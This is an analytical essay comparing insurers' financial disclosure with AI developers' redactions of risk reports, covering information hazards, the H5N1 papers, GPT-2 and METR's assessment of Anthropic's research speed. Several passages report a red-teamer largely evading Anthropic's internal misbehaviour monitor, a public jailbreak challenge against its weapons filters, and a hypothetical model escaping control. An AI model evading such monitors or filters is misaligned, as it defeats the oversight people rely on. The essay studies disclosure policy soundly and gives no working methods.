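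The standard argument against secrecy is that it encourages rumours. If the law let insurers hide bad news to prevent runs, customers would know this and would trust good news less. Suppose one of 20 insurers is failing and none publishes its capital. Customers of the other 19 can't tell that theirs is sound, so a rumour could start a run on any of them. If all 20 published their capital, the 19 sound insurers could answer the rumour with evidence. The IMF reports that IVASS stressed timely decisions and clear communication during the Eurovita crisis, to prevent panic from spreading to the rest of the Italian industry.

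Late corrections can also be more alarming than early disclosure. Delaware Life, an American insurer, had told regulators that about 3% of its investments involved other businesses connected with its owner. Cohen (2026) reports in *Walter fallout tests state annuity regulators* that the corrected figure was at least 39%, or more than $17 billion. Two banks paused sales of its products, and the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for the company but kept its rating at A−. The owner and the company deny wrongdoing. If Delaware Life had published the higher figure every year, customers might have disliked it, but they wouldn't have had to wonder what else was wrong.

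The danger of a run is therefore a better reason for delaying bad news than for leaving it out permanently. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, lets a listed bank delay announcing a temporary shortage of cash if the news would endanger both the bank and the financial system. The delay must be in the public interest, the bank must be able to keep the shortage secret, and the authority that supervises its disclosures must consent.

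### What happened when insurers did publish

European insurers published their first SFCRs in 2017. Gatzert and Heidinger (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Market Reactions*, studied share prices around the publication dates for listed EU insurers that reported in English, and found that investors reacted. According to Hanika's (2025) summary of their results in *Market discipline in life insurance*, key figures mattered more than the text, and the solvency ratio mattered most. But these investors were shareholders, whom the insurer doesn't have to pay when they sell, so even a sharp fall in the share price doesn't force it to sell assets.

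Hanika looked at customers instead, using data on 58 German life insurers from 2016 to 2023. Customers can react to an SFCR without reading it, because Germany's largest comparison website shows annuity offers next to financial strength ratings based on the published solvency ratios. Among the weaker half of insurers, a fall in the ratio was followed by slower premium growth and, in only one of the two statistical models, by more surrenders. Customers of the stronger half showed no clear reaction.

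The effects were small. By Hanika's main estimate for the weaker insurers, premium growth would be about 1.6 percentage points lower in the year after an insurer's published ratio halved. Two of the 58 insurers had ratios that averaged 32% and 47% over the eight years, excluding transitional measures, which are temporary allowances that ease insurers into the Solvency II rules. Both published these figures and were still in business at the end of the period. Their customers had some reason to stay calm, because the allowances lifted both insurers above the legal minimum and Germany has a guarantee fund for life policies. Even so, their survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that an alarming number in a report will start a run on an insurer.

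The SFCR is also supposed to produce a mild reaction from customers. Insurers whose ratios fell tended to raise them again the following year, especially if they were weak to start with. In Hanika's simulation, a life insurer that knows its customers will respond to its ratio holds more reserves and is 57% less likely to default. But if competition leaves insurers with very thin margins, stronger reactions from customers can make default more likely in the simulation.

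### Why American regulators tell the public less

In the United States, large insurers also carry out an ORSA and file a summary with their state regulator. In Europe the results stay private because no law requires insurers to publish them. American states go further by making the summary confidential and exempting it from public records requests and subpoenas. They follow a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association. The model law's stated reason is that the summary contains trade secrets and other sensitive information that, if disclosed, could harm the insurer and put it at a competitive disadvantage.

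A second NAIC model law covers risk-based capital, the American counterpart of the Solvency Capital Requirement. It forbids insurers and their agents from advertising how an insurer's capital compares with the requirement. The figure is meant to help regulators decide when to step in, and the model law's rationale is that ranking insurers by it would be misleading. An insurer may publish a correction if it can prove to the regulator that somebody else has printed a materially false statement about its figure.

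Insurers' public annual statements contain the numbers needed to work out the ratio, so an analyst can calculate it in a minute. A customer would have to know that the statement exists, find the right page and understand the result. Hanika notes that American ratios often don't reach policyholders in a form they can use.

Neither law gives fear of a run as its main reason. The ORSA law mentions harm to the insurer, which could include a run, but it mentions competition too, and the advertising ban is about misleading comparisons. The ban has some merit, since an insurer with four times its required capital isn't necessarily safer than one with three and a half times. But German insurers' ratios are easy to compare, and their customers have mostly stayed. Withholding the official figure also doesn't protect an insurer from sudden bad news, because customers and investors rely on rating agencies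 instead, as when General American's investors demanded their money back after a downgrade.

### Customers who leave an AI developer

A run can happen at an insurer only if customers can withdraw a fixed sum, paying them early costs the company more than paying them later, and the customers who stay bear the extra cost. An AI developer's customers usually have nothing to withdraw. Someone who cancels a monthly subscription stops paying and gets at most a partial refund. If half of a chatbot's customers left tomorrow, the chatbot would be no more likely to help someone make a weapon, and the remaining users might get faster answers.

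Cancelling an AI subscription wouldn't protect the people most at risk anyway, such as those an AI-assisted attack might hurt, whereas a policyholder can end the contract that creates the risk.

A rush of customers from one AI developer to another is easier to imagine. If a report revealed a serious fault in a model that thousands of businesses rely on, they might all try to switch to a competitor on the same day. The competitor might not have enough computing power for everyone, so the first to move would have an advantage, as in a run. But the businesses left behind would still have the same model with the same fault, and they would be better off knowing about it, even if they had to wait a week to switch.

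A frank developer could also lose customers to a less frank one whose models might be more dangerous, which would harm the public as well as the developer. However, this problem comes from unequal disclosure, so a rule requiring both companies to publish the same facts would fix it without withholding anything.

### Investors who withdraw their money

Even a steep fall in an AI developer's share price would not be a run, though developers' need for a great deal of outside money makes investors look like better candidates for starting one. When an investor sells a share, the buyer pays for it, not the company. The company doesn't have to sell its computers cheaply to pay departing investors, as General American would have had to sell its bonds.

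A company that spends more than it earns is more vulnerable when it next needs to raise money. Each investor may contribute only if others do, because a half-funded developer could run out of cash before its next model is ready. A frightening risk report could then make a funding round collapse even though every investor would have joined if the rest had. The collapse would be self-fulfilling in the same way as the run of 2007. Short-term loans would put a developer even closer to General American's position, since lenders could demand repayment as each loan came due.

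If a frank report caused funders to abandon an AI developer, the direct losses would fall on investors and lenders, who took a commercial risk and have a strong claim to know about it. It would be odd to hide a danger from them so that they keep funding it. The public could suffer if a developer short of money cut its safety staff or released a model too early because it needed the revenue. But that harm depends on managers' choices, which lawmakers can restrict directly. Less money might also slow development and reduce the danger, whereas an insurer's forced sale of assets has no such benefit for its policyholders.

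### Employees and the public

The closest match to a run may be resignations among a developer's own safety researchers. If a report convinced some of them that the company was reckless and they resigned, the company's models would become more dangerous for everyone, which would give the remaining researchers another reason to leave. Redacting the public report would do little to prevent this, because the researchers often wrote the report or can read the full version.

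A report could also alarm the general public. People might avoid a useful medical tool, or politicians might pass a hasty law, but neither would make the danger described in the report more likely. A run on a sound insurer is different because the fear itself causes the loss people were afraid of. Fear of a model that can design pathogens doesn't make the model more capable, and it may well reduce the danger if frightened voters demand better safeguards. A report could still set off a harmful rush by attackers to use a flaw before the developer repairs it, but that harm would come from misuse rather than lost confidence.

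The risk that the public will misunderstand a technical result is a reason to explain it properly, though a developer might cite it as a reason to withhold the result. For example, a headline could turn a 3% failure rate on one test into a claim that the model is out of control. Insurers face the same problem with their solvency ratios, and the EU has responded with a new part of the SFCR for policyholders rather than with secrecy.

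### Does any AI rule protect public confidence?

The state laws, the EU code and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention protecting public confidence as a reason to withhold information, though the two companies' open-ended lists of reasons could allow it. A developer could also try to justify a redaction on "public safety" grounds by arguing that panic is dangerous. Under the state laws, the developer would have to show that the redaction was necessary to protect people's safety, and preventing a fall in trust or in its share price wouldn't be enough.

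One of California's reasons for keeping some documents confidential is that publishing them could hinder the response to an incident. This is the closest AI equivalent to withholding information to prevent a run, and it makes sense in an emergency. If a dangerous model had escaped its developer's control, officials might need a few hours to warn hospitals or power companies before an announcement jammed the phone lines. A regular risk report describes dangers that the developer has had months to assess, so it would rarely contain anything that needed this kind of delay.

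## Can published details about a model help someone misuse it?

Details in a public risk report can help someone misuse a model, but some help far more than others. Knowing that a model could assist with a biological weapon gives an attacker almost no practical help, while a description of an unrepaired hole in its safeguards could provide the only information the attacker lacked. California's SB 53 and Anthropic's policy each cover both kinds of detail with one phrase, "public safety". Whether public safety justifies withholding a particular passage depends on what the passage contains.

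### What makes true information dangerous

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies these risks partly by the kind of information involved. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the risk because a skilled reader can work out the details. Just showing that something is possible can help others do it, as the first nuclear bomb helped countries that wanted their own.

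A text can create an attention hazard even if all the information in it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a text that points to the most promising ones shortens the search. Risk reports are prone to this because developers write mostly about the dangers they consider worst. Bostrom notes that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

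Secrecy can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A visible redaction likewise shows an attacker where to look. This partly justifies explaining redactions with notes as vague as "public safety considerations", although such notes frustrate honest readers as well as attackers.

The term is very broad. It also covers a company losing its intellectual property to a rival, and even a filmgoer learning the ending too soon, so a developer that calls a passage an information hazard still has to say who would be harmed. Even when a hazard exists, Bostrom thinks the best response is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information can far outweigh the harms. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

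### Weighing the harm

The harm that disclosure adds is roughly

H = N × Δp × D,

where N is the number of people who want to do harm and are able to use the information, Δp is the rise in each one's chance of success, and D is the damage that a success would cause. On the other side is S, the harm that scrutiny prevents, for instance because an outside reader spots a mistake in the safeguards and the developer corrects it. If misuse is the only concern, the developer should withhold the information when H is larger than S.

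Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list factors that help estimate these quantities. Δp is zero for attackers who could have discovered the information themselves. Others couldn't use it even after reading it. Publication makes the most difference to people in between, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Where this zone lies depends on what is published. An abstract insight may help only experts, whereas a ready-made tool also helps people with little skill.

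Suppose 100 people want to use a model to cause a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, so the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. The developer then publishes a test score, which helps 20 of the 100 choose a more useful model and raises each of those 20 people's chance of success by one in 100,000. This adds 20 × 0.00001 × 1,000, or 0.2, expected deaths a year (H). If the score also leads an outside expert to notice that the safeguards are weak, and the developer's improvements cut everyone's chance by a tenth, they prevent about one expected death a year (S). In that case, publishing the score was the right decision because S is larger than H.

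If the developer instead publishes a weakness it hasn't repaired, perhaps 80 of the 100 can exploit it, and their chance rises to one in 1,000. H is then 80 × 0.0009 × 1,000, or 72 deaths for each year the weakness goes unrepaired. Publication has little benefit, because the developer already knows about the weakness and can repair it without telling anyone.

A larger death toll, D, increases both the deaths that publishing causes and the deaths it prevents. If the disaster would kill 100,000 people instead of 1,000, publishing the test score causes 20 deaths a year and prevents about 100, so publishing is still better. To justify a redaction, a developer therefore has to argue both that the potential harm is catastrophic and that the passage would help attackers more than it would help the people trying to stop them.

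Nobody can assign these numbers with confidence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts that real-world statistics can't support an estimate of how likely AI is to help someone build such a weapon. The formula is more useful for comparing two passages about the same danger, because D is the same for both and only the other terms matter.

A developer might also argue that withholding a passage is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision, and suggest that researchers instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. If every developer relied on the argument, all of them would publish, each citing the others as the reason.

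### From a warning to an unrepaired weakness

Attackers need less skill to use more specific information about a model, so both N and Δp tend to rise with the level of detail. Fewer readers need that detail, however. Millions of people have an interest in knowing that a model is dangerous, but only a few specialists can do anything useful with the exact wording of an attack, and the developer can send it to them privately.

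A statement that a model has crossed a danger threshold is among the safest details to publish. Anthropic's safeguards report covers models that have, or may have, the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attacker who reads this learns that the model may be worth trying, which is an attention hazard, but the attacker could have found that out by asking the model. If the model is unreleased, the statement mainly helps thieves, who learn that it is worth stealing. For everyone else, this is the most important fact in the report, because governments need to know about a danger to prepare for it.

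Attackers can learn a little more from a test score. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier versions of its filters, 339 people got past the filter on the first question about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight questions, and they needed about 50 hours each on average. This result could encourage attackers, since the filters can be beaten, but 50 hours of skilled work might also put them off. Scores are more dangerous when attackers can use them to find the model with the weakest filters, or the step of making a weapon that a model helps with most. Anthropic's table of results identifies the eight questions only by number.

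The scores in the same table let readers check Anthropic's claim that answers from a model without filters consistently scored much higher than those people extracted from the filtered model. The averages across the eight questions support this, at about 7.0 marks for the unfiltered model and 4.8 for the extracted answers. But on the second question, the extracted answers scored higher, with 4.8 marks against 4.4. The comparison is imperfect because the table counts only extracted answers that reached the pass mark.

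Developers need to take more care when publishing test methods, because the questions in a good weapons test show which steps experts consider hardest, and the marking scheme contains the answers. The rest of the method is mostly harmless, so a developer can publish how many people took part, how skilled they were, how long they had and what counted as a pass. Anthropic also warned that the filters it planned to release were smaller than the ones people had attacked, and might be weaker. That limitation is serious, but an attacker learns very little from it. Readers can't judge whether the test questions were the right ones without seeing them, so somebody outside the company has to see them in private.

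Whether publishing a safeguard's design helps attackers depends on how much detail the developer gives. Anthropic lists its main layers of defence: filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower and more powerful monitors, manual vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and payments of up to $26,000 to people who report ways around them. Attackers would probably discover most of this on their own. Knowing exactly what triggers a filter would help them much more, because they could test requests against a copy until one got through.

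The case for secrecy is clearest when a weakness has not been repaired. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes how an employee of METR spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses internally to monitor its models for misbehaviour. The system caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic published that result but left the strategy out of the public version, so readers learn that the monitoring has a serious gap without learning how to exploit it.

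This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the developer repairs the weakness. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, four months after it closed a gap that had left contractors' conversations without biological weapons filters. If it had announced the gap in January, the contractors would have learned that their access was unfiltered. By August the news was almost useless to an attacker, but readers could still ask how the gap had lasted 11 months.

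Anthropic says it can often adjust its filters within one to ten days, although attacks that expose a fundamental flaw may take weeks or months to deal with. If a report comes out every three to six months, a redaction made to protect a filter should therefore often be out of date by the next report.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu spreads between people. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person.

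The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which can only make recommendations to the US government, reviewed the papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the information someone would need to repeat the experiments. The board wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus without explaining how to make one. AI developers now try to do the same by warning about dangers without publishing the methods.

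Three months later the board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6 (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The researchers had clarified their results, and the majority concluded that the altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and it worried that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information.

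The six dissenters, who had read the same manuscript, thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as lethal as the original strain and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. So the two sides disagreed about both H and S, although they were experts who had seen everything and questioned the authors. Readers of an AI risk report have much less information for judging a developer's claim that a passage is dangerous.

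The first recommendation also had a practical problem, because the scientists and health officials who could use the withheld details needed a way to get them. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to redact the papers if the US government developed a way to share the details with them. In March 2012 NSABB was still calling for a secure way to share such information with people who had a legitimate need for it. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports that on 20 April the director of the National Institutes of Health announced that he and the health secretary supported full publication. The papers came out that year.

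An attack based on the papers would have proved the dissenters' point, but the lack of one doesn't show that they were wrong, because it could mean that few people wanted to try.

US policy afterwards focused on the stage before research begins. Under a 2013 framework, the health department could fund certain H5N1 experiments only if, among other conditions, it expected the results to be widely shared. Epstein describes this requirement as mandatory. It makes funders consider publication before there are any results. AI developers could similarly decide before a test which results they will release, which would make it harder to come up with a safety reason for withholding a bad score after seeing it.

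### GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2019 over GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's. It announced the model but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, then released them in stages. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker first and the public later.

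Critics thought OpenAI's delay in releasing the largest version of GPT-2 was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software flaws are often disclosed after only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several. OpenAI released its version in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

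The students showed that secrecy couldn't keep GPT-2 from capable people for long, but secrecy could still have kept the model from everyone else for a few months. Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging secrecy only by the most capable attackers, such as governments that run disinformation campaigns, because many other attackers have less talent and computing power. Far more people can rebuild a model from a published description than could have come up with the original idea.

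OpenAI's failure to find misuse is weak evidence that release was safe, because convincing fake reviews are hard to detect. It also doesn't show that the delay was useful, because there was no comparison case in which OpenAI released everything on the first day.

A risk report also differs from GPT-2 and the flu papers because it usually describes a danger without providing the means to cause it. Someone who downloaded GPT-2 had the tool itself, and the flu papers explained how to make a virus. A risk report should therefore help attackers less on average. The exceptions are passages about a model's safeguards, because the reader may already have access to the model and need only a way around the safeguards.

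### Does openness help defenders more?

Computer security experts have a strong argument for openness. They say attackers will find flaws anyway and defenders can't repair what they don't know about, so hiding a flaw mostly protects the attackers. Several AI researchers applied this argument to language models. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so others could prepare defences. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this was a reason to release them.

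Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the argument works for software because software is unusually easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete solution was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

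Many kinds of AI misuse exploit weaknesses that are hard to fix. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can change that. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real ones. Attackers can also use a published detector to improve their fakes. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and its developers found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant share of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

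Their argument is convincing for dangers that lie outside the model, such as a disease with no vaccine. It applies less well to a weakness in the model's own filters. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can repair the filter for everyone at once. Publishing the weakness after the repair carries little risk, and other developers can check whether their filters have the same problem. If the developer has let people download the model, it can't repair the copies, and a published weakness may stay useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs them.

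AI models may have changed some of the other factors since 2020. An attacker who doesn't understand a technical paper can now ask a model to explain it, so more people can use research they couldn't have produced themselves. The same help could let skilled attackers discover more on their own, so publication would matter less to them. Which effect is larger probably depends on the subject.

The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, compares open-source software with the military. Programmers benefit from showing their code to strangers, who find flaws in it. An army keeps its landmine maps secret because outsiders can teach it little about where to put the mines. An AI filter resembles both. Outsiders can find flaws in it, which is why Anthropic pays them to, but nobody has built a filter that stays secure once attackers know everything about it. Anthropic admits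 that the monitoring it uses inside the company relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". That is a good reason to withhold the details, but it should also worry readers, because the protection could weaken suddenly if the details leaked.

Defenders don't always need details to be published. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who study a developer's filters learn details that could help attackers if leaked. They think developers can probably manage this risk with measures used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and on-site rooms for reading documents. If these measures work, a public report needs to support only the scrutiny that private evaluators can't provide.

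Charnock and colleagues point out that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that gives evaluators so little time can't rely on them to replace everyone who might have read the withheld material.

### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic says at the start of its May 2025 safeguards report that the internal version contains more detail, including "information that could enable threat actors". It says it also left out proprietary information and preliminary analyses that it was still refining. The reason for leaving out the preliminary analyses has nothing to do with misuse. A developer can publish such results and label them as preliminary, and an early sign of danger may be the result that readers most need.

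Anthropic's wording has since become looser. In the *2025 pilot risk report*, the test for withholding text was that it "would directly increase risks related to misuse". The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the word "directly", but the Mythos Preview report of April 2026 dropped it. The change may be only editorial, but read literally, the new test covers much more, because almost any frank statement about a model's abilities could indirectly help some attacker.

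The Mythos Preview report also has a stricter test for withholding commercial secrets than for withholding text that could help with misuse. Anthropic withholds commercially sensitive text only if the public benefit doesn't justify revealing it. It mentions no such comparison for misuse, so even a tiny increase in risk would justify a cut, however useful the passage was. In the terms used above, the test is whether H is greater than zero, but it should be whether H is greater than S. Anthropic may well weigh the benefits in practice. NSABB set a higher bar for withholding information in 2012. It supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near future, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it.

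Footnotes in the Mythos Preview report give the reasons for individual redactions. At least seven cite intellectual property. One that cites public safety appears where a reader would expect it, after a sentence about situations in which the monitoring might be more likely to miss something. A footnote to the passage on METR's three weeks of attacks cites intellectual property, so the missing text may describe how Anthropic built the monitoring system, although a reader might have guessed that it described the weaknesses METR found. Anthropic also withholds some text so that future models don't learn it from their training data.

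These short notes would be more useful if companies used them to state which kind of content was missing. A company could often safely print "Details of a weakness that we have not yet repaired" when its report already discloses the weakness. Readers would then know that the cut should be temporary and could look for the missing text in the next report. If the note said "Test questions", readers would know that the cut is probably permanent and that they should ask who outside the company has seen the questions.

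### Insurers' cyber defences

Insurers publish very little that anyone could use to hurt strangers, but details about their computer systems would be an exception. Suppose an insurer keeps its customers' medical records on an old system with a flaw that criminals know how to exploit. Naming the system in its SFCR would create the same kind of hazard as a developer describing a weakness in its filters. Criminals could steal the records, or lock the system and stop the insurer from paying claims.

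None of the grounds for withholding information in Article 53 of Solvency II clearly covers this danger or the risk of kidnapping. From January 2027, those grounds won't apply to the risk profile at all, including operational risks such as a cyberattack.

This gap shouldn't matter much in practice, because the insurer can describe the risk without describing the flaw. Policyholders need to know that an attack could interrupt payments, how large the loss might be and whether the insurer has enough capital to bear it. Leaving out the software's name would hardly influence their decisions, so the name isn't material and the insurer needs no permission to omit it. The supervisor can ask for the technical details in private.

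Cyber insurers hold more dangerous information. They ask applicants how they protect their networks, and they know how much each policy would pay towards a ransom. A list of customers with weak defences and generous cover would be very valuable to a criminal gang. An SFCR doesn't need to include details of individual customers, and a duty of confidentiality would normally keep those details private. The insurer also has a strong reason to keep the list secret, because it would have to pay any resulting claims.

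## Is it a good reason that disclosure would speed up rival AI developers?

A company can be justified in withholding a research method that rival AI developers could copy to speed up their own work. The risk of speeding up rivals rarely justifies withholding how fast the company's own research is moving, or how sure the company is about that speed. Readers can't easily tell which kind of information is missing, and withholding either kind benefits the company commercially. The main example is METR's assessment of November 2026, from which Anthropic cut most of the key evidence because disclosing it could speed up rivals.

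### How a rival's gain could become the public's loss

The argument has four steps:

1. A report tells rival developers something useful that they don't already know.
2. The rivals build more capable models sooner.
3. Dangerous abilities arrive earlier, or more companies have them at the same time.
4. Governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare, so a catastrophe becomes more likely.

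If disclosure would help rivals build better models, a company has an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, because it would lose customers to them. The public has a reason to accept that secrecy only if disclosure would also make dangerous abilities arrive earlier or spread more widely, leaving less time to prepare. A developer does not establish this public harm by proving that its rivals would benefit.

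Suppose the leading developer is 24 months away from a model that can run a major cyberattack, and its nearest rival is 30 months away. If a risk report saves the rival three months, the first such model still arrives in 24 months, but the leader is three months ahead instead of six. If the leader had planned to spend five months on safeguards before releasing the model, it must either cut that work short or let the rival go first, and the public loses something. The longer lead would have done much less for the public if the leader had planned to release the model immediately.

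The argument therefore depends on what a leading developer does with its lead, and the evidence is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads. But Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. A lead may make such caution easier, although Anthropic has not promised to use its lead that way.

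Any developer can also claim that the world is safer while it stays ahead, because it is more careful than its rivals. At most one developer can be right about being the most careful, but the claim is equally convenient for all of them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores covered unreleased models too. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR could date these models by when most employees got access. Outsiders who rely on release dates would miss a model that Anthropic's researchers used every day but the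 company never released.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval allows for uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the analysis. METR also tried other assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty across the test tasks, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. It thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In the past year, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it used to make in about 13 months if the ratio is 1.1, or in almost three years if it is 2.9.

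The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The benchmarks alone therefore don't show whether the pace of progress had barely changed or almost tripled. Drawing on other evidence as well, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers can follow much of the benchmark analysis, but they can't see some of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

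METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. The polls also don't measure the acceleration itself, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the results and find that none is useful.

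*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Governments would have good reason to check that finding, but the evidence that Anthropic removed includes details about bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic removed

METR saw evidence that it could not describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

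The case for secrecy is probably strongest for the bottlenecks. If Anthropic's researchers had lost months to a problem and then found a way around it, disclosure could save months for a rival with the same problem. Disclosing an intermediate measure might also help a rival, if the measure showed early in training whether a new method was working.

An estimate of algorithmic progress is less useful to a rival. It measures how much less computing power a developer needs for the same result because its methods have improved. If a rival learned that Anthropic's methods had become, say, five times as efficient in a year, it would still have to find those methods. The same number helps the public judge how soon more dangerous models might arrive and how much a limit on computing power would delay them.

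Withholding forecasts is harder to justify. A rival could use Anthropic's forecast of when AI will take over most research to plan its own spending, but that forecast is also one of the main things governments need to prepare. This reason for secrecy is supposed to protect the time they have to do so.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions more harmful. If a withheld table gave a clear answer, a trustworthy evaluator could report that answer without publishing the table. But when experts who have seen the table disagree about what it means, other experts might notice something they missed if they could see it too.

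Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on X. Brinsa reports that he conceded they made METR's findings harder to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competing labs speed up. He gave both reasons for the same cuts, so readers can't tell which passages Anthropic would have published if its own profits had been the only thing at stake.

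Three weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic explained its secrecy a little differently in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that it couldn't share everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its solution was to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Estimates of algorithmic progress are presumably training information, which Anthropic treated in October as commercially sensitive. In November it described its cuts in terms of their effect on other developers. The two descriptions are compatible, but the later one sounds more public-spirited, and Anthropic didn't need any new facts to adopt it.

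METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The result would have been evidence of how Anthropic uses its lead. A large share for safety would have supported the claim that the public benefits when Anthropic stays ahead.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

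The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describe the speed of the company's research differently. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that, according to the report, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems.

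In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

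METR's suggestion is sensible, because 1.97 and 2 differ by 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. A reader of the public sentence could reasonably imagine a factor of 1.3 or 1.5.

The public sentence could have been true even if METR's later estimate is right. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's earlier progress. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is still less than double.

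The exact wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR reviewed this part of the August report and agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. To judge this for themselves, readers needed to know how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its speed.

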